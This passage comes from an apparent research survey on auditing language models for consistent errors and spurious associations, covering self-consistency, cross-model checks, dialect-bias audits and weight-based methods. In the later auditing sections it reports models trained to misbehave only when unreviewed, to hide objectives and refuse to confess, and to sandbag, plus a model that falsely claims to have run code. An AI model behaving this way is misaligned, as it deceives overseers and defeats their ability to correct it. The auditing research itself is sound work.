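Wang and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a simple kind of learner. In their setup, each person is a point on a sphere, with similar people close together, and has a label of +1 (born in Russia) or −1 (born elsewhere). The sphere is divided into correlated regions, which cover about a fraction ρ of its surface, and a noisy region. Within any one correlated region, 99% of the people have the same label. In the noisy region, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a learner can get it right only by memorising it.

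The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in a correlated region where most labels are positive, −0.98 where most are negative, and 0 in the noisy region. The learner uses kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of nearby training points. Its confidence is the absolute value of its output, and the detector flags any answer whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. A good detector would pass every answer the learner has memorised and flag its guesses about cases absent from its training data.

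How this works out depends on the learner:

- If it smooths over its training data, its output approaches the regional averages. It is confident about strangers in the correlated regions, and it has no confidence even about training examples in the noisy one, so the detector fails in both.
- If its kernel is extremely narrow, it reproduces each training label and outputs zero almost everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has not learned that surnames predict anything.
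- If it combines a smooth kernel with a tiny, narrow spike at each training point, it can memorise the examples and also generalise. This is the interesting case, because language models do both.

The proof for the combined learner relies on earlier results, which show that the average squared gap between the learner's output and the true regional average shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Large gaps at new points therefore become rare. In the correlated regions the regional average is 0.98 in size, so the learner's confidence about a stranger there will almost always exceed any threshold below 0.98. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector passes nearly every guess.

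The theorem doesn't rule out thresholds above 0.98. The combined learner outputs exactly +1 or −1 on its training points and values of about 0.98 in absolute value on unseen points, so in this ideal setting a threshold of 0.99 would separate the two groups. An auditor could use that gap only if they knew the strength of the association very precisely and confidence had almost no other source of variation. If 99.9% of the labels in a region were the same, the threshold would have to be above 0.998.

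As in the surname experiment, the guesses are mostly correct, because 99% of strangers in a correlated region have the label the learner predicts. The theorem is about unsupported answers, only a few of which are false.

Kernel regression also differs from a language model. It is mathematically equivalent to a neural network with infinitely wide layers trained under particular conditions, whereas real models have layers of finite width, learn new internal features as they train and use a different loss. Wang and colleagues did find that detection got steadily worse as ρ increased in small ordinary networks. The theorem is best read as explaining why good generalisation and easy detection can conflict, and the evidence for large models has to come from experiments.

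### Newer models and longer reasoning

Tan and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026) did, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain any difference between their results.

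Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem and measured how often two wrong answers to it were the same. If n of the answers are wrong, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, this probability is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With six wrong answers, four of one kind and two of another, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. It is 1 if all six are identical and 0 if they all differ. The table gives the averages for three mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests.

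| Test | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in every comparison. It also made them rarer, so the two modes failed on different problems, and the harder problems that remained might by themselves produce more similar mistakes. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems. The AMC comparison for the larger model had too few, so its increase to 0.59 is weak evidence.

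Reasoning leaves an auditor fewer errors to find, but those that remain are more likely to repeat across samples. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement between samples still detected errors well overall. For the smaller model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. These scores cover all errors, including the many that vary from sample to sample, so they don't conflict with the failures that Tan and colleagues found on consistent errors alone.

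Weighting each answer by the model's confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a simple majority vote. In a selector that combined several signals for the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the final answer counted as evidence that it was correct when reasoning was off, but as evidence that it was wrong when reasoning was on. One possible reason is that the reasoning has already settled the answer, so the probability shows only how firmly it was settled.

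Agreement among a model's answers can depend on a spurious cue. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where at least four-fifths of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the options, majority-vote accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement had come from the options' positions. The samples came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions, so the percentages are rough.

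*From Tokens to Semantics* reports results for GPT-5.4 that look much like the older ones. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven tests. For 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the test, the method classed all the answers as having the same meaning.

The 99% figure came from summaries of financial texts and probably overstates the problem. The method grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, so two summaries with different figures could end up in the same group. A more graded measure of similarity, applied to the same GPT-5.4 summaries, scored 0.75, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so the summaries must have differed in ways the coarse grouping missed. An auditor can solve this problem with a better comparison, which makes it easier to deal with than an answer that never varies.

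Token probabilities helped identify some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. A score that combined these probabilities across all the sampled answers to a question reached between 0.56 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4. But between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers with a single meaning scored as more certain than the typical correct answer. A strong association should produce errors like these, which are both consistent and confident.

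*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares models and finds that those that apply a concept more consistently also tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes. A developer who chose a model for its consistency might therefore get one whose errors are harder to notice. The paper leaves open whether the most consistent concepts within a single model are also the most vulnerable.

### Asking a second model

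The best scores on consistent errors have come from bringing in another model. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's activations. They combined it with the probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose λ, the weight on the second model, using separate validation data. With this weighting, the AUROC on consistent errors rose by nearly 6 points on average for probes trained and tested on the same questions, and by about 8 points for probes tested on a different set.

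Much of the gain from a large second model seems to come from its knowledge. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the first model's probe scored 0.825 on consistent errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, with 85% of the weight on the larger model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on it was 100%, so the first model's activations added nothing. A small second model could still help. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.813 by itself, but combining it with the first model's probe raised the score to 0.845.

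Other methods need no labelled errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the average difference in meaning between a model's answers and those of several models from other developers. If one model always answers "Russia" and the others always answer "Bulgaria", the difference is large even though each model's answers are consistent. On SimpleQA, using this measure raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to guessing, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

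Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used the second model's perplexity, which is higher when that model assigns a lower probability to the first model's answer. If the first model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second assigns that token a probability of 2%, the perplexity is 50. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own entropy. When Qwen-7B was used to check OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90.

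The same method failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. With Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own entropy gave an AUROC of 0.85.

Researchers disagree about how often models share errors. Tan and colleagues built their method on the observation that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure may overstate the models' independence. The Llama model is five times larger and may have answered many of the questions correctly, and the 9.6% excludes questions where it usually, but not always, gave the same wrong answer.

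Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

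In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The rate of shared errors also varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them errs. Across four example pairs on GPQA-Diamond, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

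Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often models make the same error, because they offer only a few wrong answers. Open questions allow more varied errors, but an association favours one particular answer, and models from different companies may share it because they learn from much of the same web. If two models have both learned that people with "-kov" surnames usually come from Russia, the second is unlikely to disagree when the first wrongly says that someone named Petkov is Russian. Hamidieh and colleagues warn more generally that models with similar pretraining data may agree on an error, which would make the score too low.

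None of these studies sorted the errors by cause, so their gains may come mostly from mistakes that only one model makes. Researchers could test this directly with the invented profiles by training one model on data with ρ = 0.9, then checking its answers with other models trained at values of ρ from 0 to 0.9. That would show how different a second model's training data must be for it to detect the first model's guesses.

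## Behavioural audits that use other comparisons

If a model always answers "Russia" when asked where Ivan Petkov was born, an auditor can't find the error by comparing those answers with each other. The auditor can instead compare them with the model's answers about a person with a different surname, with other models' answers, or with the model's behaviour after further training. These comparisons can expose a consistent error, but they require the auditor to know more in advance than a contradiction audit does.

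### Changing only the cue

A matched pair consists of a treatment input, which contains the cue, and a control input, which is identical except for the cue. The auditor scores the model's response to each and averages the difference over n pairs:

D = (1/n) Σ (treatment score − control score)

The score can be a rating, a probability, or 1 for one decision and 0 for the other. Suppose an auditor writes 100 records of people born in Bulgaria and makes two copies of each, one with the surname Petkov and one with the surname Martin. If the model answers "Russia" for 30 of the Petkov copies and 2 of the Martin copies, D is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

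The record determines the birthplace, so D should be zero. The auditor has to know in advance both this and which cue to change. As Eisenstein argued, such knowledge about invariance has to come from outside the data.

McKenna and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models judge an inference from the given text or from memory. A typical item asks whether "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the first statement with one that doesn't imply the second, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and a third, larger model were about twice as likely to accept the invalid inference if they had called its conclusion true.

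In another test, the researchers swapped the people and places for others of the same type, which doesn't change the right answer. The models generalised worse with frequently mentioned names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the models use names as an index to memorised statements. LLaMA-65B was a base model and GPT-3.5 had gone through instruction tuning and training on human feedback, so the behaviour seems to come from pretraining and persist after fine-tuning. However, a model may also call a conclusion true because it sounds plausible, even if it hasn't memorised it. These models are long out of date, so the method is now more useful than the reported ratios.

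### Dialect before and after preference training

The cue can also be a way of writing. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into standard American English. One pair contrasts "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". The score for an adjective x is

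q(x) = average over pairs of ln [P(x after the African American English version) / P(x after the standard version)]

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so this measure is again a treatment score minus a control score. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the first version and 0.001 after the second, the pair contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

None of these prompts mentioned race. To measure stated attitudes, the researchers used prompts that described people as "Black" or "White" and included no tweets. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. The table gives the average favourability, from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the cue.

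| Cue in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Black" | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Stated attitudes improved greatly, but covert ones hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. One would also expect little change in covert attitudes from the gradient argument. Dialect affected the models' decisions too. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

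GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Aligning to What?* by applying three preference-training methods, including DPO, to Llama 3 8B themselves. None of the methods changed covert associations much, but overt associations changed more. Unlike the older models, Llama 3 linked both the most and the least favourable traits with African American English, and the neutral ones with standard English. The study therefore supports the claim that preference training leaves covert associations in place, but not that these associations are uniformly negative.

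Instruction tuning before DPO made the associations harder to shift. The average absolute change in trait scores fell from 0.175 to 0.053 for covert associations and from 0.365 to 0.032 for overt ones. Translating the preference data into African American English did not remove the pattern either. Translated data expose a model to the dialect, but they provide counterexamples only if they also show two people who write differently being judged the same way. Preference training could even make the associations worse, because reward models often score text in the dialect lower, according to evidence cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

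*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models rated the same collection of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated the tweets one at a time, the standard versions scored higher on favourable traits and lower on unfavourable ones, mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An auditor who tests one input at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks candidates.

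Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap for two of the three models in the side-by-side test. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that overt bias is milder. But the earlier test asked about a group without showing a tweet, while theirs labelled a tweet that the model could still read, so a model could describe Black people favourably in general and still mark down the labelled tweet. The largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and sophistication, so the ratings may partly reflect a preference for standard grammar rather than a stereotype about the writer.

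They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on direct counterexamples, teaching it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. The results were just as mixed when it rated the two versions side by side.

Besides the signed average, D, they report the average absolute difference within pairs. This measure detects differences in opposite directions, which cancel out in D. But random variation alone makes it positive, so an auditor should compare it with the difference between two ratings of the same text.

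Matched pairs also depend on good translations. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to Nigerian varieties of English and to housing decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so the texts contain the features the model associates with those varieties, which may not be the ones people use.

### Letting a model propose the cues

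An auditor who chooses cues by hand can miss some that affect the model's decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice. A language model reads 30 inputs for a task, such as loan applications, and lists features that might affect the decision. It then writes instructions for adding and removing each feature, and another step uses them to make matched pairs of inputs. The target model decides on both versions, and the method checks which features shift its decisions in one direction.

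Only the pairs in which the decision changes count as evidence. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the feature, and c the number in which it accepts only the other version. McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain, using approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose 1,000 pairs give b = 65 and c = 35. The feature raises the acceptance rate by three percentage points, and z is 3. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 0.3% of the time, so the result passes the usual 5% threshold. But a search that tests 50 features has 50 chances of a false alarm, so it has to lower the threshold to 0.1%, and the result fails. With 2,000 pairs in the same proportions, z is 4.2 and the result passes. An auditor who tests more features therefore needs more data for each one.

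The search tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. It found preferences of 1.5 to 6 percentage points for female candidates and for applicants from minorities. It also found preferences that earlier audits of the same kind had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 points.

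The search discards any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions, because it is meant to find biases that models act on but do not mention. An auditor looking for spurious associations should switch this filter off, since an association can be spurious even when the model cites it as a reason. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions largely because it discussed applicants' backgrounds so often.

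To check the search, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B known biases through instructions. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly discarded all 40 that the model stated openly. The filter for stated reasons caused all six misses, so this check provides little evidence about biases that the search would never propose. A language model would probably propose surnames, which appear in much of the research on bias, but it might not propose a link between a rare drug and a diagnosis.

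A pair can also differ in more than the intended cue. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for this sort of reason, and even irrelevant wording can have large effects. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that were unrelated to a task but still changed a model's answers. Some made models choose the first option or a wrong answer. Others raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on seven tests to 73%, compared with 60% for a standard request to reason step by step. Finding these extreme cases took a deliberate search, but an auditor who tries many wordings will accidentally find some that shift the answers. Extra pairs that differ only by an irrelevant change would show how large a shift to expect.

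### Comparing a model with its peers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, describe an audit called RAVEN that flags a model if its answers are both confident and unlike those of other models. The auditor has to choose topics and write prompts about them, but doesn't need to know the right answers. RAVEN samples six answers to each prompt, groups them by meaning and computes their semantic entropy. It then calculates a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

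S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 if all six answers mean the same thing. Divergence combines the share of other models that disagree with how strongly they disagree. RAVEN reports a case if the entropy is at most 0.3, at least 60% of the other models disagree, and S is at least 85.

Even a five-to-one split in answers has an entropy of 0.45, so a model can qualify only if it gives the same answer all six times. Its confidence is then 100, so S is 40 + 0.6 × divergence, and a score of 85 requires a divergence of 75. This audit can therefore flag a model for a perfectly consistent error, which a contradiction audit would miss.

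Min and colleagues ran RAVEN on five models with 360 prompts about 12 sensitive topics and found such cases in nine of the topics. Mistral, for example, consistently described Tesla's corporate governance favourably. RAVEN doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so they treat a flag as a reason for human review.

The method fails when the models share an error. If all five always answer "Russia" for Petkov, the divergence is zero, every model scores 40 and RAVEN flags nothing. If four answer "Russia" and the fifth answers "Bulgaria", RAVEN can flag only the fifth, even though its answer is correct. Min and colleagues compare models partly to set aside trends that come from shared training data, but an auditor of pretrained associations wants to find those trends.

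How much this matters depends on how far the models' training data overlap, as with the cross-model probe that Tan and colleagues trained. An auditor who compares a model with its peers must assume that most peers lack the association. A model trained mainly on Bulgarian text might be a useful peer for the surname question, because "-kov" is an ordinary ending in that language.

### Comparing a model before and after more training

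Some associations affect behaviour only after fine-tuning, as when a model trained to favour owls began to favour acacias. An auditor can look for such effects by fine-tuning copies of a model on different harmless tasks, then giving every copy the same tests as the original. The auditor also needs to fine-tune and test copies of a control model without the association, in case the fine-tuning itself teaches the behaviour. With ten tasks, three random seeds and one control model, the auditor has to train and test 60 copies, and may still miss an effect that appears only after fine-tuning on some other task.

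Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a suspected behaviour instead. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of it but update only a small random fraction p of the trainable weights. A model that already shows the behaviour in some contexts should need little change to show it in others, whereas a model without it has to learn it. Their measure is

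R = behaviour score after training a fraction p / behaviour score after training all the weights

If the fraction p is too small, neither kind of model learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, both do. The useful range varied between experiments, so an auditor has to try several values.

The first test used five versions of Qwen3-8B made to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls, even though the auditor did not supply the phrase that triggered the behaviour.

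The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which a large search over prompts had not found in the model.

Testing a single suspected behaviour takes fairly little compute. The experiments on the Qwen3-8B models took 291 GPU-hours for 993 training runs, or about 18 minutes each. Trying eight fractions with three seeds on a model and its control takes 48 runs, or about 14 GPU-hours. Testing 200 suspected behaviours would take about 2,800 GPU-hours, even on a model much smaller than the leading ones.

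The examples need not match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues used related examples to distinguish seven models with planted behaviours from the unaltered Qwen3-14B. However, they do not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method may also confirm an auditor's suspicion without revealing the context that triggers the behaviour.

The surname link would be difficult to test this way, because any large model available as a control has probably learned it too. An auditor could instead compare datasets, by checking whether the model needs fewer weights to learn to answer "Russia" for "-kov" names than to learn to answer "Portugal". But the harmless knowledge that "-kov" is a Slavic ending could produce the same difference.

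### Trials of auditors on planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often audits succeed only if they already know what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and conceal that objective, then had four teams investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a similar trial, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone.

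Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't repeat the trial once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run many times. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using supervised fine-tuning for half and KTO for the rest.

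At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table gives selected results, averaged over all the target models. In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote many varied inputs for the target model.

| What the agent could use | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus openings that the target's reply must begin with | No | 51.6% |
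| Chat, plus messages the target writes in the role of a user | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Access to internals helped only with the easiest targets. For models that had learned from documents and then had supervised training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations and given the same anti-confession training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. For the KTO-trained models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test access to the training data.

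Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence poorly. One tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions when applied to a model that wrote fixed answers to pass programming tests, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of evidence from a model's internals.

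The behaviours in AuditBench are mostly general habits. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained behaviours closer to spurious associations into Llama 3.1 8B, each linking a cue in a patient's background to a medical answer. One version of the model tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers gave an auditing agent ten of a model's answers to cases containing the cue and let it investigate for up to 15 turns.

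The agent was best at recovering the race bias and worst at recovering the age bias. Without access to the model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model's written reasoning used the planted cue. A surname association would therefore be hard to find if the model never cited the surname. Access to internals helped with the race bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to recover.

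These trials may overstate how easily an auditor could find a natural association. The agents knew that a behaviour had been planted, and in the medical trial they started with examples of it. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave readable traces in a model's activations, whereas a surname association comes from a vast number of ordinary sentences. On the other hand, AuditBench's models were trained not to admit to their planted behaviours, which makes them harder to audit than a model that has an unwanted behaviour but no training to hide it.

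Planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that their chat quality averaged 86% of the original model's. The damage affected how much an audit could reveal, but the direction varied. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy showed more signs of the bias in their activations. Among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality showed fewer signs.

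Kane and colleagues avoided these problems by testing an audit on a natural behaviour, in the model that falsely claimed to have run code. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's associations, so such tests can record an audit's successes but can't count what it missed. AuditBench can instead count a success as a failure, because it did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. An agent that reported only one of those would have failed the trial.

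## Detection from activations, weights and training data

An auditor who has a model's weights or training data can look for an association there without first finding a question that exposes it. No single weight in a real network holds the link between "-kov" and Russia, so the auditor has to choose which directions in the weights or activations to examine and work out what each represents.

### Reading a classifier's weights

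Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, describe a method called BEE, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The method has four steps:

1. Embed the name of each class, such as "offensive", and use these vectors as the starting weights of a linear classifier.
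2. Train the classifier on embedded examples, keeping the embedding model fixed. The weights for each class move towards whatever helps to predict it.
3. Extract phrases from the training texts, and use a language model and a lexical database to remove any that relate to the meaning of a class.
4. Score the remaining concepts against each class and keep those at the top of the ranking.

If w_k is the trained weight vector for class k and c is the embedding of a concept, the score is

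score = w_k·c − (the smallest w_j·c over all classes j)

Suppose the embedding of "football" has a dot product of 0.30 with the weights for "offensive" and 0.10 with those for "non-offensive". The difference, 0.20, is the word's score for "offensive" and marks it as a possible spurious cue.

The formula uses the final weights without subtracting the starting ones, so a concept that was close to a class name before training can score highly even if training never moved the weights towards it. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge they can't formally separate shortcuts in the embedding model from those in the new dataset. They think most come from the dataset, partly because image concepts they found with one embedding model also misled networks trained independently of it.

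In CivilComments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, BEE linked "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate" to offensive comments, and "work" and "talk" to inoffensive ones. "Troll" and "hate" are close to what makes a comment offensive, so the filter probably let through some concepts that a good classifier should use.

In notes from chest examinations, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Notes about ill patients tend to name the disease, while notes about healthy ones often mention an examination that showed no problems. The classifier chose "no finding" even for a sentence saying that the chest examination had found signs of disease. Adding the phrase to every note raised the classifier's recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered it for "finding" by 2.2%. This average effect is small, and adding an unrelated phrase instead would show how much of it came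 from adding any text at all.

The main claim for BEE is that it can find shortcuts when the training and validation data contain no counterexamples. Methods that analyse a classifier's mistakes can't do this, because a perfect shortcut causes no mistakes on such data. To test this, Păduraru and colleagues removed the counterexamples from CivilComments and trained a classifier with a penalty that kept all classes equally similar to each concept on BEE's list. Accuracy on the group of comments that the classifier handled worst rose from 18.6% to 31.3%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Penalising random concepts raised it only to 19.1%, so BEE had found real shortcuts.

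When a cue predicts the class perfectly, the data cannot show whether the cue or the intended feature defines the class. The filtering step therefore needs outside knowledge to tell them apart, as Eisenstein's argument implies, and BEE will miss any shortcut that this step wrongly treats as part of the class.

Păduraru and colleagues tested BEE only on classifiers, and it doesn't carry over easily to models that write text. In a language model, the closest equivalent of a class's weights is the output layer's row for a token such as "Russia". The model multiplies this row by its final hidden state, the vector it has computed from the prompt, to get the token's score. An auditor who calculates this product for the prompt "Ivan Petkov was born in" therefore learns no more than by prompting the model and reading its score for "Russia". An auditor could instead train a classifier on the model's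 activations, for example to sort biographies by country, but any shortcut the classifier learned might come from the auditor's biographies rather than from the language model.

### Finding a direction without naming it

GRASP, the method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, works on models that write text and needs no list of concepts. The paper mainly tests it on the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code. The proposed explanation for this misalignment is that the training examples share a malicious persona as well as a task, and the model learns both.

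The method treats the gradient from each example as the sum of a spurious part and a task part, and makes three assumptions about them:

- The spurious part points in the same direction in every example and varies only in size.
- The task part is spread over many directions, because insecure code contains many kinds of flaw.
- The spurious part is much larger on average, because the pretrained model doesn't expect every programmer to be malicious.

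If these hold, one pattern dominates the total change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns ranked by strength, can then find it. Each pattern pairs an input direction v with an output direction u. The overlap between the strongest pattern and the true spurious one is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r) − a noise term

where m is the size of the average task gradient, a is the average size of the spurious part, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. If m is a fifth of a and r is 16, the overlap is at least 0.9, ignoring noise. If m is twice a, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

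To use GRASP, a developer fine-tunes the model once, records u and v for each adapted matrix, and discards the result. The developer then fine-tunes the original model again, this time removing the part of each gradient g that lies along the recorded pattern:

g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

GRASP was tested on a 32-billion-parameter coding model by sampling 100 answers to each of eight general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 59.1% of the answers were misaligned, or 4.0% if incoherent answers are left out. With GRASP, none of the 800 were. The model still wrote insecure code, the intended task, in 92.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version that found the direction from labelled examples let misalignment return to 9.8% after two passes through the data. GRASP also worked on human-written text, though less completely. Fine-tuning on right-leaning Reddit posts about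 finance raised the chance of a right-leaning answer on other political topics by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP cut the rise to 6.1 points.

A model learns these associations in fine-tuning, and the method would do little about an inherited surname link. The third assumption fails because the model already predicts that link. GRASP is also designed to keep whatever the pretrained weights contain along the pattern. If the pattern were the surname link, GRASP would hold s at about 1 in the two-weight model, even if the fine-tuning data contained many counterexamples that would otherwise reduce it.

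When the method is used for detection, it gives an auditor a direction, but the auditor still has to work out what that direction does. Every fine-tuned matrix has a strongest pattern, whether or not that pattern is spurious.

### Clusters in the output layer

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the same decomposition to the output layers of finished models. Each pattern gives every token a score. Without running the models, Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest patterns and measured how similar those tokens' rows were to each other.

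In Gemma-2-2B, the clusters were the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions, and their similarity scores differed by less than 0.003. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, words from several languages replaced some clusters of brackets and punctuation. Other clusters, present in both Qwen versions, contained words that Miyashita judged unfit to publish. Miyashita concludes that these clusters come from pretraining and that post-training doesn't remove them.

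The changes in Qwen may be smaller than they look. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a pattern unchanged but reverses its token list, and Miyashita's code prints only one end of that list. Qwen's patterns after the first are also similar in strength, so small changes in the weights can mix or reorder them. Either effect could make a cluster seem to disappear.

A cluster shows that the model tends to raise the scores of certain tokens together when its hidden state points in a particular direction. It doesn't show which prompts produce that state, or how often it occurs. The tightest cluster in Gemma consists of English words spelled with the long "s" that printers used before the nineteenth century, but Gemma doesn't normally answer in that spelling.

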